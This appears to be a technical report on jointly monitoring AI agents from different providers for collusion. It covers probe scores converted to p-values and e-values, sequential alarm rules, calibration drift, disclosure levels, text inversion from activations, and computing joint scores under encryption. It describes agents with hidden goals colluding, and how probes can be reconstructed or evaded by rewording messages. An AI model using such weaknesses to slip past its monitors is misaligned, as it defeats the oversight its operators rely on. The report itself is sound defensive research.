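Suppose that in one round the p-values are 0.04 for the negotiating agent, 0.03 for the checking agent and 0.60 for the record-keeper. If scores are independent and follow bell curves, and collusion raises each colluding agent's score by two standard deviations, the likelihood ratio is about 26 for the negotiating and checking agents together, 2.1 for all three agents, and below 0.5 for each of the other pairs. The generalised ratio is the largest of these four, 26, and it also identifies the negotiating and checking agents as the suspects. The average of the four ratios is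 7.3. The generalised ratio and the average need different thresholds, because choosing the group with the highest ratio after seeing the scores also produces higher ratios when all the agents are honest.

Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best for every group, and doubt that one exists. The best choice depends on how many agents collude and how strongly the collusion shows. If one agent's score jumps, the highest single score is the right statistic. If the scores of two of four agents rise together, comparing the top two with the rest works better. When combining scores over time, the maximum is better for detecting agents that collude rarely but conspicuously, and the sum for those that collude constantly but faintly.

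Mohsin and Rahman tested a version of the generalised ratio that adapts to the size of the group. It detected 82% to 95% of collusion attempts by groups of two to seven agents, while a statistic designed for exactly two colluders did badly on larger groups. The highest single score also remained effective at every size, so a deployer who doesn't know what collusion would look like has little reason to start with anything more complicated.

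### Adding up evidence over several rounds

A single round rarely provides enough evidence for a conclusion, so Rose and colleagues propose accumulating evidence over time. But a monitor that checked an ordinary p-value after every round and stopped at the first low one would eventually raise a false alarm in any honest workflow.

A monitor can combine scores from models with different internals by converting them to e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, which here is that the agents are not colluding. *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) interprets it as the payout on a one-dollar bet against that hypothesis. If the monitor starts with one dollar and bets everything it has in each round, its balance is the product of the e-values so far. If the agents are not colluding, the chance that this balance ever reaches $100 is at most 1%,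 however often anyone checks it.

A simple formula for turning a p-value into an e-value is

$$e = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{p}}.$$

When nothing is wrong, $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average of $0.5/\sqrt{p}$ over that range is exactly 1. The input has to be a p-value, not a raw suspicion score. Rose and colleagues propose putting the test statistic directly into such a formula, which would turn a high suspicion score into evidence of honesty unless someone first converts it to a p-value. They left testing the sequential method to future work.

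Suppose an order takes many rounds of negotiation, and the agents' p-values are 0.04, 0.03 and 0.60 in every round. The e-values are 2.50, 2.89 and 0.65.

Multiplying the agents' e-values gives 4.66 per round. The running product is 21.7 after two rounds and 101 after three, which passes the threshold of 100 and sets off the alarm. Averaging the e-values gives 2.01 per round, and the alarm goes off in round seven. The checking agent's e-values alone would set it off in round five, two rounds sooner, because the average includes the record-keeper's unremarkable e-values.

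Rose and colleagues prefer a formula that averages over a family of similar formulas. With it, the product would take five rounds instead of three. The parties should fix the formula in advance, since choosing it after seeing the scores would invalidate the guarantee.

Multiplication has two weaknesses even when its assumptions hold. Each unremarkable agent lowers the product, and five more like the record-keeper would reduce it to 0.52 per round, so the alarm would never go off. The running total also tends to shrink while every agent is honest, typically by 44% a round with three agents. If the agents began colluding after ten honest rounds, the total would need about seven more rounds to reach 100.

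To catch collusion that starts late, monitors commonly reset the total to 1 whenever it drops below 1. This changes the guarantee from a 1% chance of a false alarm over the whole order to an average of at least 100 rounds between false alarms. To counter dilution, the monitor can multiply the e-values within each possible group and average the products, as in HELIOS. In the example, this gives 3.84 per round and an alarm in round four.

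### Agents that read the same conversation

Multiplying the agents' e-values is safe if their scores are independent when nothing is wrong. That independence is doubtful in a shared workflow, because the agents read the same messages. For example, if a supplier sends an innocent but odd message about a confidential rebate, all three agents' scores may rise. Rose and colleagues assume the same independence when deriving two of their group statistics, and acknowledge that it generally fails.

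In the extreme case where the three agents always have identical p-values, the product would eventually raise a false alarm in about 11% of honest workflows instead of the intended 1%. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) also warns that products have a large variance even when the e-values are independent.

The average remains valid no matter how the agents' scores are related. Vovk and Wang show that, without assumptions about that relationship, no other rule that treats the agents alike does better in general. But a monitor that keeps a running total for each agent can average the totals instead of the e-values. In the example, this raises the alarm in round six instead of seven.

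Six rounds is no faster than separate alarms would be. Three agents with a threshold of 100 each could have a combined false alarm rate of up to 3%, so each needs a threshold of 300 to keep the overall rate at 1%. The checking agent's score passes 300 in round six. In this example, the advantage of a joint score depends entirely on an independence assumption that the manufacturer has not checked.

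The manufacturer can keep most of that advantage by collecting a large number of honest runs of the complete workflow, computing the combined score for each, and ranking a new run's score among them. This produces one p-value for the group, which already reflects any tendency of the agents' scores to rise together. This method requires matched scores from every provider for the same honest orders, so it involves more data-sharing than separate calibration.

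All of these rules, including the average, also need each round's p-value to be valid given the earlier rounds. Whatever has happened so far, an honest agent must have at most a 4% chance of getting a p-value of 0.04 or below. This is hard to ensure in long conversations because the odd message about the rebate stays in the agents' context. It may raise their scores in every later round, and the monitor would then count one innocent message repeatedly. At a p-value of 0.04 each time, a single honest agent would reach 100 in six rounds. Calibrating on whole conversations, and comparing round five with round five of honest conversations, reduces the problem but does not remove it. A more cautious monitor would take one score per order and accumulate evidence across orders.

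### If Provider B stays out

If Provider B declines to take part, the manufacturer loses the checking agent's e-value. The table shows the round in which each rule would raise an alarm in the example.

| Rule | With B | Without B | Valid if the agents' scores are related? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the agents' e-values | 3 | 10 | No |
| Multiply within each possible group, then average | 4 | 10 | No |
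| Average the e-values in each round | 7 | 11 | Yes |
| Average the agents' running totals | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| Separate alarms, overall rate of 1% | 6 | 6 | Yes |

Without B, multiplying works poorly because it pairs A's strong signal with the uninformative record-keeper. The manufacturer would do better to average the running totals or let A raise its own alarm, either of which would take six rounds. B's absence therefore delays the alarm by three rounds if the scores are independent, but causes no delay in this example if the manufacturer was never willing to assume independence.

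The example is a favorable case because both agents' scores are high. If only the checking agent had a hidden goal and its score were missing, the remaining scores would look normal. No rule for combining them could then do more than raise a false alarm, because statistics can't replace the missing measurement.

A text monitor can fill part of the gap, because the manufacturer already has the checking agent's messages and can convert the monitor's scores into p-values in the same way. A p-value of 0.10 in each round would give an e-value of 1.58, and multiplying all three e-values would raise the alarm in round five. But the text monitor reads the same messages as the probes, so the doubts about independence apply here too.

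B might also take part but fail to report in some rounds. The monitor can treat a missing e-value as 1, meaning no evidence. This keeps the false-alarm guarantee as long as B's failure to report doesn't depend on the score. False alarms would rise if B sent only its high scores, and the monitor would miss collusion if B withheld them.

### When calibration breaks

A p-value is valid only while honest traffic resembles the traffic used for calibration, and small changes can make it invalid. Mohsin and Rahman wrote each of their agents' special instructions in five wordings and tested the probe on wordings it had not been trained on. Honest agents given such instructions scored higher than expected, so thresholds set in the usual way produced too many false alarms.

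To correct this, they set the threshold on a wording the probe had not seen in training, which reproduces the shift. The actual false-alarm rate was 1.0% with a target of 1% and 5.6% with a target of 5%, and the monitor still caught 86% of attempts. To do the same, the manufacturer would hold back some prompt wordings from the providers' training scenarios and use them only for calibration.

Calibrating on the wrong kind of traffic does much more damage. Alpman and Altun set a threshold for 5% false alarms on one collection of harmless prompts and applied it to another. A transferred probe flagged 31% of the new harmless prompts and the model's own probe flagged 27%, so the calibration data, rather than the transfer, caused most of the excess false alarms.

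Accumulating evidence makes such errors worse. Suppose honest scores follow a bell curve and drift upwards by half a standard deviation. A fixed threshold set for 1% false alarms would then give 3.4%, about as large an error as Mohsin and Rahman saw when they moved their probe between tasks. The average e-value would rise from 1 to about 1.5, and a running total would tend to grow every round, so a single honest agent would be certain to raise a false alarm eventually, after about 70 rounds on average.

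A model update can cause the same kind of drift, and a provider may update a model without its customers noticing. Bakker and Louizos found that probes based on anchor texts kept their accuracy through updates better than ordinary probes did. But a probe can still rank cases well after all its scores have shifted, so the provider has to recompute its p-values after every update, and the manufacturer should restart any running totals.

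The manufacturer can also check for drift on its own. Among orders that its staff have checked and found honest, about 5% of each provider's p-values should be below 0.05. If 10% are, the calibration has failed, and the joint score should not trigger any action until the provider has fixed it. The check needs a steady supply of verified orders. With 1,000 of them, about 50 p-values should be below 0.05, and chance alone would seldom produce more than about 65.

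## Choosing what leaves each provider, and what it gives away

The rules for combining evidence need only one number per agent in each round. Provider A could send the manufacturer less than that or far more, up to the activations themselves. Sending more lets a joint monitor do more, but it also increases A's risk of exposing its users' text, its model and its probe.

### Five levels of disclosure

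In Llama 3.3 70B, one token's activations at one layer are 8,192 numbers, which take up 16 KB at 16 bits per number.

| What leaves the provider | Size per message | What a joint monitor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations for every token, at one layer | 16 MB | Train new probes, look for unknown patterns, recheck old messages |
| Compressed activations (300 numbers) | 600 bytes | Run one shared probe on several models |
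| A score | 2 bytes | Add up evidence across agents and rounds |
| A yes-or-no flag | 1 bit | Count flags, or wait for two at once |
| Only the group's result | Nothing about any single agent | Raise an alarm without showing which agents caused it |

A month of scores for 10,000 orders, with ten messages each, would take up 200 KB, the same space as the raw activations of about 12 tokens.

The main benefit of raw activations is that the monitor can choose how to analyze them. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists methods that an outside evaluator could use with access to a single layer, such as sparse autoencoders, which break activations into interpretable features. If someone discovers a new form of collusion, a monitor with stored activations can train a probe for it and recheck last month's orders. Stored scores don't allow this, because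 they measure only what the old probe was trained to detect. A provider can send much less than 16 MB, because collusion probes usually use only the activations from the end of a message, and the activations for one token take up 16 KB.

Compressing activations can preserve most of the information a probe uses. When Bakker and Louizos replaced activations with angles to 600 anchor texts, the AUROC of probes for unsafe content fell only from 0.965 to 0.949 on one dataset and from 0.886 to 0.875 on another. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) similarly argues that moving a monitor between models requires matching only the structure visible to the probe, not the entire hidden state.

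Scores can be much coarser than two bytes. A p-value based on 1,000 honest messages has only 1,001 possible values, which fit in ten bits. A provider could go further and report only which of four bands the p-value falls in: up to 0.01, 0.01 to 0.05, 0.05 to 0.2, or above 0.2. For a band from $a$ to $b$, the monitor can use the average of the earlier e-value formula over the band:

$$e = \frac{1}{\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}}.$$

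The average e-value when nothing is wrong is still exactly 1, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds. In the running example, the p-values of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.60 become e-values of 3.09, 3.09 and 0.69. Multiplying them raises the alarm in round three, the same round as with the exact p-values. The example happens to suit these bands, and the alarm would take longer if the p-values were just above a boundary.

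A flag loses more information, and its usefulness depends on the threshold. If each provider flags only the top 1% of honest scores, neither 0.04 nor 0.03 raises a flag, so the monitor gets no sign that both agents looked odd. A looser threshold works better if the monitor acts only when both providers raise a flag. In the earlier calculation, where collusion raises both agents' scores by two standard deviations, separate alarms caught 48% of cases and summed scores caught 69%. If each provider flags 10% of honest messages, the two-flag rule catches about 58% with the same 1% false-alarm rate. Like the sum, this rule assumes that the agents' scores are independent when nothing is wrong.

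With encryption or trusted hardware, the parties could compute a joint score and reveal only the result. The manufacturer could use the same rules as before, but it would not know which provider to ask about an alarm, and it could no longer check each provider's p-values for drift. The result should be a plain alarm instead of a total, because if only A and B contribute to a sum, A can subtract its own score and learn B's.

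### Recovering text from activations

The manufacturer already has its agents' messages, so it would learn little about them from activations. The exposure is greater if A's activations go to B, or to an outside company that runs the monitor, because the recipient might recover the text A's model has read, including suppliers' confidential prices. The manufacturer might also recover text that A withholds from it, such as the model's full reasoning.

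*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard language model, different prompts produce different activations except in contrived cases, so the activations identify the text. Its method recovers a prompt one token at a time by testing candidates on a copy of the model. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from the small model GPT-2 without error, in 28 seconds on average. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) also studied GPT-2 and concludes that GPT-2's last-layer activations are as sensitive as the original text.

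*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an outside monitoring company may be able to recover text from a closed model's activations without having a copy of the model. One of the paper's hypothetical attackers is a safety auditor who receives activations to check a model's behaviour, a role close to that of a joint monitor's operator. The auditor collects activations for its own texts and uses them to train a second model that turns activations back into text.

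On Llama 3.3 70B, this recovered mental-health questions with an F1 score of up to 91, where 100 means every token matches. The score reached only 60 on coding questions, which were less like the auditor's training texts. With access to the weights, Dong and colleagues recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of a smaller Llama model, with an F1 score of 87.

They also tried to block recovery by adding noise, dropping some of the numbers and reducing precision. None of these worked without badly damaging the model's answers. But in their setup, the altered activations went on to the model's remaining layers, so any noise made the model worse. A provider could instead add noise only to a copy sent to the monitor, which would leave the model unaffected. The probe would then be less accurate, and these tests do not measure that trade-off.

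Sending the activations for only the last token of each message should help protect the text, because Nikolaou and colleagues' method for recovering it needs every token's activations. They argue that the last token's activations alone identify the whole prompt in principle, but they leave an efficient way of recovering it to future work. A message of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 2 KB to write down, so the 16 KB of activations for one token are large enough to hold it. Even a 600-byte summary could hold a message of about 280 tokens. These sizes don't show whether anyone could extract the text from such a summary, but Bakker and Louizos designed theirs to make probes portable, not to protect privacy.

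A two-byte score is too small to hold a message, but it still reveals something about the message it was computed from. *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes software for running probes on live models, notes that probe verdicts derive from what users write, and advises operators to disclose what they monitor and keep the results only as long as they need them. More scores reveal more, and a provider that sent scores from 300 different probes for each message would in effect be sending compressed activations.

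### Protecting the model from rivals

Even ordinary outputs can expose part of a model. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models through the company's public interface, using the probabilities the models assigned to possible next tokens. A model computes probabilities for tens of thousands of tokens from a few thousand activations, which leaves a pattern that an outsider can use to work out the model's width. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

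*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and Morris, 2025) later used the same pattern to recover hidden prompts from next-token probabilities, and in one test raised the share recovered exactly from 17% to 60%. A provider that shared raw activations would reveal its model's width without any attack, because the recipient could simply count the numbers in each activation vector.

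A more immediate worry for providers is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but their terms of use generally forbid customers from using distillation to build competing models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

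A joint advisory issued in September by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) names those three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and lists the extraction of reasoning text among their tactics. It also alleges that Moonshot used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the predecessor of the best open-weight model the manufacturer could host itself.

The scale of distillation is disputed. The agencies call it the core of these companies' development strategy, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the published figures do not measure its role in China's wider AI sector. The advisory also dates DeepSeek's campaign to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, among the models DeepSeek copied. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over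 sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

Reasoning text is valuable to a rival because it shows the steps towards an answer as well as the answer. Activations could be more valuable, since a rival could train its own model to reproduce them. The campaigns that Anthropic and the agencies describe used text, so copying from activations is a concern about the future. Martindale notes that rivals can buy conversations from third parties, which is harder to stop than direct attacks. A joint monitor's archive of messages and activations from several leading models would therefore be an attractive target.

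The countermeasures could also interfere with monitoring. The agencies advise providers to look for unusually heavy use and to subtly alter responses when they suspect distillation. A manufacturer that runs thousands of staged orders to calibrate a monitor might look like a distiller. If A's systems then altered the responses, the calibration runs would no longer resemble real traffic, and the manufacturer might not notice. The manufacturer should agree on these runs with each provider beforehand.

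### Protecting the probe

A probe is easier to evade once someone knows what lowers its score. For a standard linear probe, an exact score for one token reveals the value of $w \cdot h + b$. Anyone who also has the activations $h$ for enough tokens can solve for $w$ and $b$. With 8,192 activations per token, that generally takes 8,193 exact scores. A provider that sends both activations and scores should assume that the recipient can reconstruct the probe. If scores from the probe on the record-keeping agent get out, the manufacturer should assume that this probe can be reconstructed too, because the agent runs on an open-weight model and anyone with the text can compute its activations.

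Nobody can solve those equations without the activations. But the manufacturer would have the text and score of every message, and with enough of these pairs it could train an imitation of the probe, much as distillation copies a model. The manufacturer has little reason to evade its own monitor, but a dishonest employee or a supplier's agent might want to, and either could reword a message until its score dropped. The manufacturer should therefore keep the scores away from the agents and from most of its staff.

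Coarser reports slow this down but may not stop it. The closest evidence is from *Language Model Inversion* (2023), which found that enough repeated queries can reconstruct a model's output probabilities even when the interface returns only sampled text. A provider can limit repeated queries by scoring only real orders, refusing requests to score rewordings, and reporting once per order instead of after every message. The manufacturer would then learn of a problem later, but still in time to cancel the order before paying.

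### How a security task force ranks access

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, report the work of a task force at RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, which Google supported. Their Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each type of access to a closed model contributes to different security risks. A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access, medium means that the access helps but is not the main route, and low means that it contributes only indirectly. These are four of its rows and four of its risks:

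| Type of access | Stealing the model | Learning enough to rebuild its capabilities | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries and reading outputs | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Low | High |

The matrix's high theft rating for reading internals probably overstates the risk of sharing activations alone, so it supports a provider's refusal to share them less than it first appears to. The rating covers both activations and weights, and the reasons given for it are copying the weights and stealing the architectural blueprint. No joint monitor needs the weights to leave the provider. Hurel and colleagues also describe all the ratings as indicative, and they wrote them for outside evaluators, not for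 paying customers.

The access levels in the matrix come from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), who are less worried about the risk. They consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think technical and legal safeguards can manage most of the danger. But they warn that an evaluator who works for several AI companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. The operator of a joint monitor would always work with several companies, so the same risk would apply.

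### Whether sending only scores is enough

The matrix has no row for probe scores. The closest row covers queries and outputs, which the manufacturer can already send and read as a paying customer. A score adds two bytes to a response that may be thousands of words long, so it seems to deserve a low rating for model theft. Sharing only scores also keeps users' text and the model's reasoning with the provider. The risk of distillation is therefore a good reason for a provider to refuse to share activations for joint monitoring, but a weak reason to refuse to share scores.

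Sharing scores does less to address concerns about safeguards. The matrix already rates queries as high risk to safeguards, partly because attackers can learn from a model's refusals. An exact score would help them more than a refusal, because it shows whether each attempt came closer to getting through. Reporting one of four bands at the end of each order removes most of that feedback. In the running example, the joint monitor performs just as well with bands if orders take at least three rounds and the provider reports a band for every round.

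The manufacturer also needs a way to investigate an alarm, and a score alone isn't enough for that. A's own staff could examine the activations and report what they find, so the activations would never have to leave A. Storing them is practical if A keeps only those from one layer at the last token of each message. For 10,000 orders a month with ten messages each, this takes about 1.6 GB, compared with 1.6 TB for every token if messages are 1,000 tokens long. A could also store only the text and recompute the activations when needed, as long as it still has the same version of the model.

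If the manufacturer receives only a score, it gives up the ability to check A's work. With the activations and the probe, it could recompute the score itself. A score alone could come from an outdated probe, or from no probe at all, and the manufacturer could not tell.

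## Computing the joint score under encryption

Two families of methods let the parties compute a joint score without seeing each other's scores. In secure multi-party computation (MPC), several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. With homomorphic encryption (HE), one party computes on data that another has encrypted, and only the key holder can read the result.

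The computing time depends mostly on how much of the work happens under encryption. Adding three finished scores takes almost no time, and applying a probe to encrypted activations takes a fraction of a second. But running a whole language model on encrypted text can take minutes per token.

### Adding up scores without revealing them

Additive secret sharing, the simplest MPC technique, is enough if each provider runs its own probe in the ordinary way and wants to hide only the score. It works on sums, so the parties take logarithms to turn the product of their e-values into a sum. In the purchasing example, the e-values for one round are 2.50 for the negotiating agent, 2.89 for the checking agent and 0.65 for the record-keeper. Their natural logarithms, multiplied by 1,000 and rounded, are 916, 1,060 and −438.

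All arithmetic wraps around at 10,000, the way a clock wraps around at 12, so −438 is the same as 9,562. A real system would use a much larger number.

1. Each party splits its number into three shares. It picks two at random and chooses the third so that all three add up to the number. Provider A splits 916 into 3,271, 8,904 and 8,741, which add up to 20,916, or 916 after wrapping.
2. Each party keeps one share and sends one to each of the others.
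3. Each party adds up the three shares it now holds.
4. The parties combine these three subtotals.

| Secret number | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's 916 | 3,271 | 8,904 | 8,741 |
| B's 1,060 | 5,618 | 2,047 | 3,395 |
| The manufacturer's −438 | 7,130 | 4,486 | 7,946 |
| Subtotal, after wrapping | 6,019 | 5,437 | 82 |

The subtotals add up to 11,538, which wraps to 1,538. Dividing by 1,000 and undoing the logarithm gives a joint e-value of about 4.66, the same as before.

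A single share reveals nothing, because any share is equally likely whatever the secret number is. Belikov and Fedotov (2026), in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, point out that MPC relies on separate operators that do not collude, which is hard to arrange in many deployments. This reliance is a serious problem when outside servers hold all the shares, but it matters less here because B keeps one share of its own number, and A and the manufacturer cannot reconstruct the number without it. However, everyone has to be online. If B's server fails, the others have to start again without B.

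Publishing the total would undo much of this protection. With only two parties, each could subtract its own score from the total to find the other's. With the manufacturer's number included, A learns only that the other two add up to 622, but the record-keeper's score is usually unremarkable, so A could still make a fair guess at B's. The parties should therefore keep the running total in shares and publish only whether it has reached 4,605, the scaled logarithm of 100. In the example, it reaches 4,614 after three rounds, and the alarm goes off.

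### Why a threshold costs more than a sum

Adding secret numbers requires no messages between the parties, because each party adds its own shares. Multiplying two secret numbers does require messages, because the product includes terms such as A's share of one number times B's share of the other, which neither can compute alone. Comparing a total with 4,605 takes many such multiplications. The result depends on how the shares carry and wrap when added, so the parties have to work through the total's binary digits while keeping them secret. Finding a maximum takes a sequence of these comparisons.

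For three agents, even this step adds little delay. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug--Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes a two-party system that runs an entire neural network on secret-shared data in under 10 milliseconds per prediction when it processes predictions in large batches. Adding parties slows the computation. In *Federated Inference* (2026), the time to run very small neural networks rose from under a second with two parties to several seconds with five, even without communication delays. A single comparison requires far less computation than any of these networks, so it should take well under a second.

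The combination rule also affects the overhead. Averaging the agents' running totals, which is valid even if the agents' scores are related, adds about as little overhead as any rule can. Each provider keeps its own running total unencrypted, and the parties need only one secret sum and one comparison with 300. In the example, the sum is 298 after five rounds and 823 after six.

Multiplying within each possible group and then averaging is dearer, because it needs products of secret e-values. It would seem to need a separate product for every group, but for three agents the group products add up to

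$$(1+e_1)(1+e_2)(1+e_3) - 1 - e_1 - e_2 - e_3,$$

which takes two secret multiplications per round, plus one to update the running total. Each extra agent adds only one more multiplication, although it more than doubles the number of groups.

The parties can agree in advance to reveal the individual scores for any order that sets off an alarm, so that the manufacturer can still find out which provider to ask about it. The scores for all other orders stay secret.

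### Applying a secret probe to secret activations

An outside auditor might have a better collusion probe than the providers do. The auditor would want to keep its probe secret, and each provider would want to keep its activations secret. Homomorphic encryption suits this situation because a linear probe needs only multiplication and addition until the final step.

Provider A encrypts the activation vector $h$ with its own key and sends it to the auditor. Without decrypting anything, the auditor multiplies each encrypted activation by the matching probe weight, adds up the products and adds the constant $b$. It sends back the result, which A decrypts to get $w \cdot h + b$. The usual encryption scheme for this, CKKS, packs thousands of numbers into one encrypted block and operates on all of them at once, with tiny errors in the results.

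Luo, Ma and colleagues built SealCall, which works in much this way, to check an agent's tool calls before they run (*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, 2026). The agent's operator turns the user's task, the proposed call and the relevant history into a vector of 256 numbers and encrypts it. An outside audit service computes the dot product of this vector with each of 16 encrypted examples of unsafe calls. The operator decrypts the 16 results and blocks the call if the highest exceeds a threshold.

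Computing each score under encryption took 0.176 seconds on one thread of a laptop processor, not counting network time. The same calculation took about 19 microseconds without encryption. Encryption therefore made it roughly 9,000 times slower, but it was still fast enough to check a purchase order. The encrypted and unencrypted decisions agreed in all 760 comparisons.

SealCall encrypts representations of text and tool calls, not activations, so we can infer little about joint monitoring from its accuracy. On 1,252 recorded tool calls it had an F1 score of 0.840, where 1.0 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms, and it wrongly flagged 11% of safe calls. An ordinary logistic regression on the same information scored 0.913. In a separate timing test, the regression took 0.043 seconds on an input of 1,150 numbers. This speed is encouraging for white-box monitoring, where the standard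 probe is a logistic regression. At SealCall's settings, one encrypted block holds 4,096 numbers, so the 8,192 activations of a large Llama model would fill two blocks and should still take well under a second.

SealCall's operator is trusted with everything, so it can compute the maximum and apply the threshold after decrypting. Joint monitoring has no such party, so both steps would have to be done under encryption, which is harder.

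Provider A could also reconstruct the probe, because it would have both the activations and the exact scores. At 10,000 orders a month and ten messages per order, A would collect the 8,193 scores it needs in about two and a half days. Luo and colleagues acknowledge a similar leak in SealCall, where an operator that can choose its queries can recover the examples of unsafe calls.

The auditor can prevent this by adding a secret random number $r$ to the encrypted score before returning it. A then decrypts the score plus $r$, while the auditor holds $-r$. These are two additive shares of the score, so the parties can continue with the secret-sharing method. *Secure Transformer Generation with Encrypted KV-Cache Reuse* (Zhang, Javidnia et al., 2026) describes this combination as a common design in encrypted AI, with HE for the linear steps and MPC for the rest. The parties would still have to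 turn the raw score into a p-value, which takes three secret comparisons per score if they use the four coarse bands from earlier.

### Running the whole model encrypted

The model itself can also run under homomorphic encryption. The customer encrypts its prompt, the provider runs the model on the encrypted text, and the customer decrypts the answer. The provider never sees the text or activations in readable form, so it can't run an ordinary monitor on them.

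Min, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *HE-Guardrail* that a monitor can run under encryption too. They tested three existing detectors of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) on an encrypted version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One of them, JBShield, is similar to a white-box probe. It takes the 4,096 activations at the last token of the prompt and measures how far they point in two directions, one associated with harmful content and the other with jailbreaks. It blocks the answer if both measurements exceed their thresholds.

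HE can only add and multiply, so it cannot compare the score with a threshold directly. Min and colleagues approximate the comparison by applying three polynomials in turn, of degrees 15, 27 and 29, equivalent to a single polynomial of degree 11,745. The result is close to 0 or 1 but not exact. A small part of a blocked answer could therefore remain in what the customer receives, so the researchers add random noise to hide it.

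The encrypted detectors made the same decisions as the unencrypted ones in 99.7% of cases. JBShield needed about 5 GiB of extra memory, compared with 110 GiB for a detector that uses gradients and 140 GiB for a separate monitoring model. None of the three delayed the answer on two H200 graphics processors (GPUs), because the model wrote its 200 encrypted tokens so slowly that the detectors always finished first. Min and colleagues report the added delay but not the total running time.

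JBShield also failed to make the model safer. It blocked 23% of attacks on average, but the share of attacks that succeeded stayed at 11.0%, so it seems to have stopped only attacks that would have failed anyway. The separate monitoring model reduced the share to 7.1%. Encryption did not cause JBShield's failure, since the unencrypted detectors made almost identical decisions.

Several other groups have measured how long encrypted models take. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) both timed Llama-3-8B as it processed a prompt. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, and *Cachemir* (2026) speeds up this step by reusing encrypted results from earlier tokens. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) keeps the entire process on the server,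 while other systems need the customer's help with each token. For MPC, *From Models to Services* (2026) gives a figure for an earlier system, PUMA, and *FuseFSS* (2026) splits a smaller model's computation between two servers.

| Task | Method | Hardware | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | HE | One H100 GPU | 366 s | Fan and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | HE | One H100 GPU | 95 s | You and colleagues |
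| Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | HE | Eight H100 GPUs | 25 s | You and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B writes one token | HE | GPU | Under 100 s | *Cachemir* |
| GPT-2 small writes one token | HE, entirely on the server | One H100 GPU | 544 s | Kanpak and Unat |
| A 7-billion-parameter model writes one token | MPC, three parties | Not given | About 5 minutes | *From Models to Services* |
| BERT-large reads 128 tokens | MPC, two servers | Two GPUs | 3 s | *FuseFSS* |

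At *Cachemir*'s rate, a 200-token answer could take up to five and a half hours. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) puts the general slowdown from HE at 10,000 to 100,000 times for models with more than 100 million parameters, and from MPC at 100 to 1,000 times. The HE range fits the table, since an H100 can process 128 unencrypted tokens with a model of this size in roughly 10 milliseconds, which makes 95 seconds about 10,000 times slower.

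Faster methods keep appearing. In *ROSETTA*, Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that *Cachemir* spends over 70% of its time per new token on nonlinear steps, which HE handles badly. They moved some of these steps to a second encryption scheme and made the whole process 1.5 to 2.1 times faster.

Memory is also a problem. Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Cerium* that encrypted processing with Llama-3-8B would need 112 terabytes, about 7,000 times the size of the model's ordinary weights. They then found a way to compress this a hundredfold. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model the manufacturer could host, has 350 times as many parameters as Llama-3-8B, and agents read far more than 128 tokens. Encrypting a whole leading model is therefore not feasible for now.

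A joint monitor has little need for whole-model encryption. It would make sense only if the manufacturer wanted to keep its prompts secret from its own providers. Otherwise, provider A already sees the text that its own model reads, so there is no reason to hide the activations from A. Even if the prompts were secret, HE-Guardrail's design would not suit joint monitoring as it stands, because a joint monitor must alert someone who will act. HE-Guardrail sends the result only to the customer, who in this case is the suspected attacker, so the provider never learns that an attack took place.

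### What differential privacy adds

MPC and HE protect the inputs during the calculation, but they do nothing about what the published result reveals. Differential privacy addresses this by adding random noise to the result. A procedure $M$ is differentially private with parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for any two sets of records $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and for any set of outcomes $S$,

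$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

In other words, nobody can learn much about any one record from the result. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more noise and more privacy.

This works well for statistics about many orders. In the earlier calibration check, for example, about 50 of 1,000 verified orders should have a p-value below 0.05. The provider could report this count with noise at $\varepsilon = 1$, which would typically change it by about one. The check would still work, and the manufacturer could not tell whether any particular order had a low p-value.

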